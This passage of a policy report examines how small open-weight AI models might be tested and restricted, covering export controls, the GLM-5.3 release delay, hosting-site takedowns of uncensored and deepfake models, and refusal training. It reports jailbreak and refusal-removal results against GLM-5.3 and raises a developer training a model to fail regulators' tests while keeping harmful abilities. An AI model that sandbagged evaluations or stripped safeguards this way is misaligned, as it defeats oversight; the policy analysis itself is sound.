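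Replacing a test that is no longer useful takes scarce expertise. For one new biology test, Wallace and colleagues had scientists with doctorates write up laboratory procedures that did not exist online, then had 12 others answer the test's questions to provide a human baseline.

A low score may also mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Meta limited each hacking attempt to 15 minutes and basic tools, and acknowledges that better tools might have raised the scores. A 2026 UK AI Security Institute study, cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), reported that larger testing budgets reveal higher success rates on hacking tasks.

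Many attempts can make up for a lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles given 367 attempts at each. So many failures would probably expose an attacker on a live system, but they would not matter to someone searching downloaded code for flaws. A person running a small model at home pays only for the electricity, and can keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning long after the official test ends.

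Puri warns that a dishonest developer could train a model to fail the regulator's test while keeping the harmful ability for real use. Companies usually have a commercial reason to make their models look capable, as Z.ai's generous description of its model's coding ability suggests, but a company can advertise its model's programming scores while hiding what the model knows about pathogens. Worst-case fine-tuning offers some protection because retraining may bring a hidden ability back. It clearly does so when the model has only learned to refuse, as with gpt-oss. The gpt-oss result is weaker evidence that retraining would work when a developer expects it and prepares the model for it.

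### Derivatives that nobody tests

Even a good test applies only to the model tested. People fine-tune open models, merge them with others, quantize them and upload the results, and these changes can weaken safeguards or add abilities. Casper and colleagues describe evaluating thousands of such models as an unsolved problem. One run through CTF-Archive at CAISI's settings could use up to 285 million tokens, with input tokens given less weight, not including any attempt at malicious fine-tuning.

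Regulators would also struggle to work out which tested model a derivative came from. Casper and colleagues estimate that current methods would need millions of pairwise comparisons to map the models on a site like Hugging Face, and these methods work poorly on merged and distilled models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording whether anyone repeated the safety tests after changing a model. The form would help a careful developer building on someone else's model, but a person who deliberately removes a model's refusals has little reason to fill it in.

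Supporters of capability testing can reply that regulators don't need to test every derivative. A model learns most of what it knows in its original training, so a worst-case test of the base model (the one that others modify) gives a rough upper limit on what its derivatives can do. There are far fewer base models than derivatives, and testing the largest model in a family also gives some evidence about the smaller ones. But the estimated limit may be too low if others fine-tune the model better than the testers did, and a derivative can exceed it if someone later distils new skills into it from a stronger model.

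Regulators could also limit the tests to a few severe harms, mainly biological weapons and serious hacking. Testing before release would come too late for fraud and short persuasive messages, because small models that are good enough at these tasks are already public.

### Who would test, and who would pay

The developer of the base model is the obvious choice for the duty to test, since it has the weights before anyone else. The EU's AI Act already requires testing, but only for models in its upper tier, which small models rarely reach. Casper and colleagues note that private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models, and that some developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of outside testers.

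OpenAI could afford to imitate an attacker with millions of dollars to spend, but a university or a small firm probably could not. Requiring them to run such worst-case tests without public money would bring back the burden that compute thresholds were designed to avoid. Puri calls for an expert regulator with enough funding to keep its tests current, but concedes it would be hard to set up. Such a regulator could run the worst-case tests for developers who can't pay for them.

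To test a model before release, an agency would need early access to the weights. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had already published it, and a US agency has no obvious way to make a Chinese company hand over a model sooner. A test after release can warn the people an attacker might target, but the developer can't recall copies that have already been downloaded.

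## Restrictions on releasing and exporting model weights

A developer who wants to limit who can use a model has to do so before publishing the weights. Faults are also harder to correct after that. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a fault for every user at once. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a corrected open-weight model helps only if people replace their old copies, which someone misusing an old copy has no reason to do.

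*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* says that government bodies recognise keeping weights private as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to require it. No one has set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models either. In practice, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release weights.

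### From licence terms to bans

The mildest restriction is a licence, which lets anyone download the model but sets conditions on its use. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows people to use, change and sell the model. It added a condition for the successor, GLM-5.3. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, explains that companies offering the model as a service must first pass a Z.ai safety review if they and their affiliates earn more than $10 billion in twelve months. Large cloud companies will probably comply, because Z.ai could sue them, but the condition doesn't cover a fraudster who runs the model privately.

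Requiring people to apply for access is stricter, because the developer checks who they are before letting them use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. This works well when the company keeps the weights and can close an account. If it hands over the weights, a single recipient can end the restriction by sharing them.

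A developer can also delay publishing the weights for a set time, or never publish them and offer the model only through its own servers. Server-only access lets the developer filter requests, keep records and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Governments can go further by requiring a licence to export a model or by banning its export.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends choosing between such options according to a model's demonstrated safety and the risks of its likely use. Capability test results would then help determine which restrictions apply to a model, whereas CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 had no such effect. Someone would still have to decide which result justifies which restriction.

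### US export controls on models

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods or technologies leave the country. In the United States, they can also apply when a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system.

The Biden administration first applied these controls to model weights in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the destination. It did not control open-weight models. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, said on the Lawfare podcast that no publicly existing model had used that much training compute. The rule therefore did not cover small models. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example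 takes about 1/140 of the threshold amount of compute to train, and its weights would be exempt anyway once published.

The exemption may also have encouraged publication. The rule covered advanced models that other countries trained on US-controlled chips, unless they published the weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave those countries a reason to release their models openly. The Trump administration then chose not to enforce the rule.

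Its own intervention, in June 2026, was much more abrupt. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic on 12 June. Under the letter, Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign persons access to its Mythos and Fable models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to press reports, an American company had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

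Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026). On 26 June, a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it.

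The directive's legal basis was doubtful. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

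Whether or not the directive was legal, it took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers. No government could do the same to a model that people have already downloaded. Foreign developers also saw an opportunity. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 almost immediately, advertising access without borders, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model based on Alibaba's Qwen.

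### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

American officials were meanwhile considering action against Chinese models that anyone could download. Some suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, according to Tech Policy Press. The security company Graphistry had suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios' request for comment, and the suspicion alone does not show that distillation took place.

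More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), which opposes broad limits. The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their main security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models they can inspect and adapt. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want the law to target unlawful extraction rather than distillation itself, because developers use distillation routinely.

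Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software that benefits from free models, so they have a commercial interest in open weights. Their argument about defenders could still be right, but the letter includes no measurements showing that open weights help defenders more than attackers. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights.

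Another suggestion is to place more responsibility on companies that run models for others. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims, and argues that firms providing access to models are often better placed to deal with misuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists platform liability as a possible safeguard. A cloud company can monitor its servers for abuse and has money to lose in a lawsuit. But someone who has downloaded a small model can run it at home without such a company, so host liability would have little effect on them.

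The most serious threat was the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. Zhou wrote in mid-October that the government had not added any Chinese developer to the list over distillation, or issued a general policy on it (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, while Anthropic changed its service to make its models harder to distil. On 21 October, China's commerce ministry was still objecting to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

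American open-weight models have so far received lighter treatment than closed ones. On 4 August, the White House showed leading companies a framework for testing models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the White House is asking developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but not American open-weight models unless their capabilities later increase sharply. Submission is officially voluntary. The government had still not published the framework in October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

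In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, through data centres elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes it as a limit on access to chips and servers. The rule restricts what developers need to train new models but does not cover published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are a plausible chokepoint for large models, but small models need far fewer of them.

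### China's draft controls

On 16 October, China's government published draft export controls covering 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the AI part would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws.

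The draft covers running a restricted model on servers abroad but exempts use through a website, an app or a programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt and future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The June directive in the United States took almost the opposite approach by restricting the use of models that never left Anthropic's servers.

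| Rule | Unpublished weights | Weights already public | Use through the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Licence needed above 10²⁶ FLOP | Exempt | Not covered |
| US directive, June 2026 | Licence needed for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Neither model was public | Licence needed for foreign access |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Ban or licence for listed technologies | Exempt | Exempt |

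Public consultation on China's draft export controls closed on 15 November. Exporters already have to register some transfers while the final rules are pending. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, so the new system is not a ban on open weights. It is also unlikely to affect many small models, since the draft targets top-ranked models and advanced agents (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026).

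### The two-week delay for GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows what a developer can do with a short delay. The model has 753 billion parameters, and even the most compressed version that KIberblick lists takes up 217 GB, far too much for a gaming card.

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. The company had trained it on practice tasks in controlled environments, and its download page, *GLM-5.3*, says its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code, it scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of the best American models in the comparison.

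GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training. This makes it less likely that testing a base model once will show roughly how dangerous its derivatives can become. But the further training was a large project by the original developer, and few outsiders could match it.

Z.ai used the two weeks to run additional safety tests and strengthen the model's safeguards. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It also opened a website where it disclosed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

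The delay gave defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers could run the model without supervision, but two weeks is very little time. To fix all the serious flaws in that time, maintainers starting on the day of the announcement would have had to fix more than 70 a day, though they may have known about some of them earlier. Users would then have had to install the fixes. KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what Z.ai achieved in the two weeks.

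The public could use GLM-5.3 during the delay because Z.ai was already selling subscriptions, starting at $18 a month. An attacker could therefore have tried it on Z.ai's servers, where the company could refuse requests or close the account. KIberblick argues that the release helps attackers less than headlines suggest, since anyone with suitable hardware could also have afforded a subscription. But it also notes that no provider can block a model people run themselves.

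Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people used or changed the weights. The download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 quantized versions and three fine-tuned ones. Some people and automated systems download a model repeatedly, so there are probably fewer users than downloads, but there are far too many copies to recover. Safeguards added during the delay protect against misuse only if nobody trains them out.

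People also disagree about how much danger the delay was addressing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August, less than a month after OpenAI signed the industry letter, that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". On the other side, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a July test of another large open model, Kimi K3, by the US and British AI safety institutes. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe result, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. This is reassuring about Kimi K3 but less so about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests.

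### Why small models are hardest to restrict

Small models are much easier to copy than large ones. Muse Glimmer's 16.8 GB file fits on an ordinary memory stick and takes about 22 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, while the full version of GLM-5.3, at 1,508 GB, would take about 34 hours. A small model also runs on a computer that many people already own, whereas KIberblick estimates that a Mac costing a little over €10,000 could barely load a moderately compressed version of GLM-5.3.

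Many countries can also afford to train small models. A thousand data-centre chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could train the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about three weeks. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty concern language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 17 build models from scratch, 19 adapt open-weight models and four do both. If one country banned the release of small models, developers in many others could still publish them.

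Distillation makes restrictions even harder to enforce, because it requires only the large model's output, not its weights. A company that offers a model through its own servers can look for customers who collect output on a large scale and cut them off, as Anthropic has tried to do. If the large model is open-weight, the distiller can run it privately and nobody can intervene.

By a rough calculation, this can take little compute. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, so generating a billion tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on them takes another 1.8 × 10²⁰. The total is less than a two-thousandth of the compute needed to train the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch. A billion tokens would not transfer everything the large model can do, and some skills may not fit into a small model at all, but a narrow skill could need much less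 data than general ability.

Restricting large models may therefore reduce the risks of small models more than restricting the small models themselves. Withholding a large model's weights denies distillers a source of training data that no one supervises, and may lengthen the adaptation window. A two-week delay would lengthen that window by about two weeks at most.

Export controls also fail to prevent many of the harms that small models can cause, because they apply to foreigners, and a fraudster may live in the same country as the developer and the victim. Just Security makes this objection and adds that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a controlled model, which would end open access. Even then, the check would cover only the first person to receive the file.

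### What restriction can gain and what it costs

The best argument for restricting weights is that it gives defenders time, which is most useful against hacking because people can repair flaws once they know about them. Leading closed models usually reach the public through company servers months before open models match them, and about a year before small models do. Defenders could use that period to find the flaws that cheaper models will later expose. Server-only access gives them a much longer head start than Z.ai did, and the developer can extend it.

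But time has little value if defenders can't use the models. Anthropic's shutdown in June cut off defenders along with everyone else, and the first exemption for Mythos 5 covered only selected organisations. Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. After a breach involving OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for its investigation because American models had refused to help. That is one company's experience, but it supports the signatories' claim that defenders sometimes need a model they control.

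Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models may increase risk by pushing people to places where nobody can supervise them. If people lose access and have no good alternative, some will use unofficial copies, and others will move to foreign cloud services or providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then know less about how people use AI.

Gomes's evidence for this is indirect, because neither of the two examples measures what happens when a government restricts weights. The first is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. It shows that controls lead to evasion, but people smuggle chips because chips, unlike weights, can't be copied, and the controls may still have slowed the buyers down. The second is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using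 public AI tools their employers had banned.

The argument about poorer countries has firmer support. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. Elsewhere, institutions usually have to run a modest model on their own machines or send their data abroad. Small open-weight models suit these institutions well, because someone else has already paid for the training and local staff can adapt the models to their own language and laws. Restricting such models would make the institutions more dependent on foreign companies.

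Restrictions would also harm privacy and research. A hospital or law firm that runs a model locally does not have to send confidential files to a provider. Outside researchers who have a model's weights can examine them for faults and test possible safeguards, whereas those who use the model through a company's servers normally see only its answers.

Gomes acknowledges that the same openness lets people remove safeguards and run models without supervision. Gomes proposes keeping weights openly available and building checks into the chips that run them. If governments do restrict access, Gomes expects that a legal alternative, such as subsidised use of monitored cloud services, would keep more people within reach of oversight, although those who want to avoid it would still leave. Cloud services also wouldn't help a hospital that wants to keep its files on its own computers.

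The case for restricting a model's weights depends heavily on how much danger to society the model adds beyond that of models already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this the model's marginal risk. For writing scam messages, the marginal risk of one more small model is close to zero because people already have many that are good enough. Withholding it would have drawbacks and provide almost no protection. The case for delay is much stronger for the first small model that can do something seriously dangerous, since nobody yet has a copy of anything like it.

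## Removing models from hosting sites and banning specific tools

After a developer publishes a model's weights, the companies that host the file can still restrict access to it. Most people look for small models on a few large sites. The biggest is Hugging Face, which had over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics, a non-profit. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers are responsible for creating models, but distribution platforms are mainly responsible for how easily people can get them.

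A site can refuse a file when someone uploads it, make visitors prove their age or accept conditions before they can get it, hide it from search results, or delete it.

### Counting uncensored derivatives

An uncensored derivative is a copy of an open-weight model modified to remove its refusals. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating this, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an investigation for the news site Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

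10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of them, about 2.4 per original. 41% of the entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

These totals depend heavily on the method. 10a Labs searched for keywords and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results, nearly a third of which were irrelevant. Nobody checked the sorting against human judgement. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an earlier search that gathered 17,104 candidates before filtering.

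The growth is easier to establish than the total. Producers published about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. A tool that automates the removal of refusals came into use that November.

### What Hugging Face removes and what it leaves up

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its developer had marketed for offensive hacking. But Stokel-Walker found that the same developer still had another GLM-5.3 derivative on the site, which visitors could download after accepting conditions. It refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the developer's own tests. Models from other developers that openly advertised hacking also stayed up, and Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only one.

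GLM-5.3 is far too large for a home computer, but the same problem arises with small models. The policy depends on what a model is designed for, yet a model without refusals will help with a phishing e-mail, a medical question or a crime novel. Its developer can also delete the word "offensive" from the title without changing the model's weights.

Hosting sites have an easier job when the fault is in the file itself. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a security researcher's scan of all 3.27 million public models on the site in November. Hugging Face disabled the five that contained malware, but people had already downloaded them 2,428 times, and one copy was still available elsewhere.

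Hosting sites can fail to keep out harmful tools even when their rules are clear. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who hosted more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of named public figures, including members of Congress. Each tool was a LoRA, a small add-on file that trains an image model to produce something specific, such as one person's face. None of the tools had an age check, and their purpose was obvious, although the site's policy forbids sexual content made without consent.

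Hugging Face had removed some similar tools after press investigations in 2025, but most of the accounts involved apparently remained. It did not act quickly then either. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that models reported in the press were still up more than a week later.

Hugging Face also lets people run models on its servers through web pages called Spaces, where it can block requests or check results. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found signs of output checks in only 3% of the Spaces it audited. It also monitored requests to image-editing tools and found that 73% were sexual, most of them attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that when the auditors prompted nine leading image editors to make a woman in an AI-generated picture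 topless, seven produced the image.

### Civitai before and after its rule changes

Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, is an example of a host that tightened its rules. The results there apply directly to small models, because popular image generators such as SDXL need only 8 GB of graphics memory.

In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content. It also stopped users from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. In May, it banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* called the site a critical resource for people making non-consensual pornography.

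Users soon re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) analysed 282,154 posts on an anonymous forum where people exchange fake nude images. It found that mentions of models and other tools spiked briefly about two months after the ban.

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) traced the movement of image models across eight sites and identified 23,947 advertised for uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, mostly sexual images and copyright infringement. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change, a large batch of Civitai's models appeared on an archive with no published content policy. *Monet* calls this a migration, but a few archivists could have copied the models in bulk, since everything in the archive is a copy from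 another site.

The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself hardly changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May. This is discouraging, but the count includes models for uses that only other sites restrict, so some of them may have complied with Civitai's rules.

Deleted models often remain available. Civitai had already banned 12% of the harmful models in the archive. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, report that 63% of the sexual-image models that forum users had shared through one archive had been deleted from the original site at least once. The samples differ, and people may be more likely to share an archive link when the original is gone. Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

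### Where removal could have more effect

The copies are less scattered than these figures suggest. Hugging Face stored files for about a quarter of the archive's harmful models, in 942 collections uploaded by only 424 accounts. About four-fifths of the collections had no description or a blank one, which makes them easy to miss on a site that relies heavily on users to report problems.

Wang and colleagues propose that sites share hashes of the files they remove. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If one site put a banned model's hash on a shared list, the others could block identical copies automatically, whatever their titles. This would work well for archives, which usually copy files unchanged. It would not catch models that had been retrained or quantized, because any change to a file changes its hash.

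The supply of uncensored language models is similarly concentrated. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers, most of whom had published only one model, but three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. Acting against those accounts would affect far more downloads than pursuing producers one at a time. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs does not measure how much harder the models became to find.

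The effect might not last, because quantizing a model is easy and other people could take over. Many other models would also be affected, since uncensored models made up only 6% of the more than 26,000 that one of the three accounts had converted.

Payment companies can threaten a site's income at short notice, which regulators often can't do. Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025 even though it had tightened its rules the month before (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). This threat doesn't work on an archive that charges nothing, because it has no card payments to lose.

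### Laws against images and laws against tools

Most existing law targets the images rather than the tools that make them. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. By 2023, 48 US states had some law against image-based sexual abuse. Some states also prohibit creating such images, as the UK does. *It Takes a Forum* points out that US law covers people who post the images and platforms that host them, but not those who supply the models or teach others to use them.

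Evidence on the federal Act's early effect is not encouraging. A week after the House of Representatives passed it, one of the largest deepfake pornography sites closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other forums over the following months. For each forum, they combined data from its ordinary pornography sections to estimate how the deepfake section would have developed without the vote and the closure. On one forum, people posted an average of 737 more deepfake items a week than estimated, and on another they posted about 3,300 more messages a week on a board used mainly for requests.

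The study cannot separate the law's effect from the closure's, and it does not subtract the activity that ended when the site closed. It also ended in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to comply with the Act's removal duty. But it shows no sign that the new law deterred people.

Laws against tools are newer:

- **United Kingdom.** In February 2025, the government announced an offence of possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. Transformer reported in June 2026 that legislation against distributing tools for non-consensual sexual images had also passed, but was not yet in force.
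- **European Union.** In its audit, AI Forensics described the EU as moving towards a ban on nudification apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The website jitendra.co reported that the EU and the UK both planned bans by the end of 2026.
- **United States.** As of June 2026, there was no explicit national ban on distributing these tools, according to Transformer. The state laws described above apply to the images.

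Unlike a site's rules, a possession offence still applies after the file has moved to another site or a private laptop. Police would have to find the file, but they sometimes search a suspect's computer for other reasons. A criminal ban also gives hosting companies a stronger reason to act than their own policies do.

Such bans work best when a tool's purpose is obvious. Of the 1,451 sexual-image models that Cui and colleagues found people sharing, 864 were LoRAs for producing a particular person's likeness, and a court should be able to establish their purpose easily. Bans are harder to apply to general models such as Wan, which produced two-thirds of the fake sexual videos in their sample. Wan's developer says it filtered inappropriate material out of the training data, but people can fine-tune the model to restore its ability to make sexual content. A ban on purpose-built tools could cover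 the fine-tuned versions while leaving Wan itself legal.

Uncensored language models are even harder to classify. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended them and judged 25% to be explicitly malicious. It considered the other 75% ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The largest group was general chatbots.

### The makers' defence and the case for friction

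Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". He also says most demand for models altered this way comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. There is no good data on who uses them. The software projects provide mixed evidence and may not be typical, since people who use a model privately don't need to publish a project.

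Security work is the most persuasive example of legitimate use of uncensored models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). But GLM-5.2 is an ordinary open-weight release, so the case shows the value of open models with looser refusals and is weaker evidence that defenders need models with no refusals at all.

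Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals look for flaws and that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. But he sees a difference between criminals doing that and someone offering the finished models to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor who works on technology ethics, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, feels torn and would like developers to find ways to customise models without removing every safeguard.

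The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) calls removal "largely symbolic" because people can pass copies through private forums and file-sharing networks, yet it still recommends making access harder. The two views are compatible if most people would give up before finding those copies.

*It Takes a Forum* found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for fake sexual images received a reply with an image or a tool. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers identified replies automatically from text alone. Even so, many people who wanted such images apparently could not make them and did not get them from the forum. Some will have gone to a commercial app, and others learned to make the images themselves. Of 172 named users who posted generated images, 71 had started out only discussing or requesting them.

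Convenience also seems to matter for language models. The number of new software projects using uncensored models began to climb in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new models. 10a Labs links the rise to a service that lets people install a model with one command. The timing suggests that listing a model in a popular catalogue affects how many people use it, though it doesn't prove that easier installation caused the rise.

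Removal should therefore work best against tools that are hard to replace. To make a LoRA of a private individual, someone has to collect photographs and train the model, so deleting the LoRA may deter people who would not do that work themselves. An uncensored copy of a popular small model is much easier to replace, because hosting sites still offer the official version and anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals.

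## Safeguards trained into the model

Official copies of popular small models will stay easy to download, so any protection has to come with the download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add programs that check requests and replies and look for suspicious accounts. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training changes the model's weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside a model, but someone who runs the model at home can delete the filter without affecting the model.

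Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, train it so that the refusals are hard to remove, or keep dangerous material out of its training data.

### Refusal training

Some of the text a language model learns from covers poisons, malware and fraud. In refusal training, the developer later trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, adjusting the weights until a refusal becomes the likely reply. They also include harmless requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

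Safety training changes how the model responds to a request but leaves most of its earlier knowledge in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" on top of abilities the model still has. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss-120b fit this description, because retraining brought out biology knowledge that the refusals had hidden.

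Removing refusals can take very little training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough to make a model give harmful responses. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may also weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

Anthropic measured how well refusals held up in GLM-5.3, a model far too large for a home computer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They tried three approaches 50 times each, according to Vonk (2026) in *Open weights, no brakes*, with success rates of 64%, 92% and 100%. With 50 attempts, the margin of error on the 64% figure is about 13 percentage points either way.

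The 100% rate came from a copy whose weights Anthropic had altered. The copy refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% for the original, and answered science questions just as well. The alteration cost about $4,400 in computing, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200. Z.ai had spent part of its two-week release delay strengthening the safeguards, but altered copies appeared online within days of the release.

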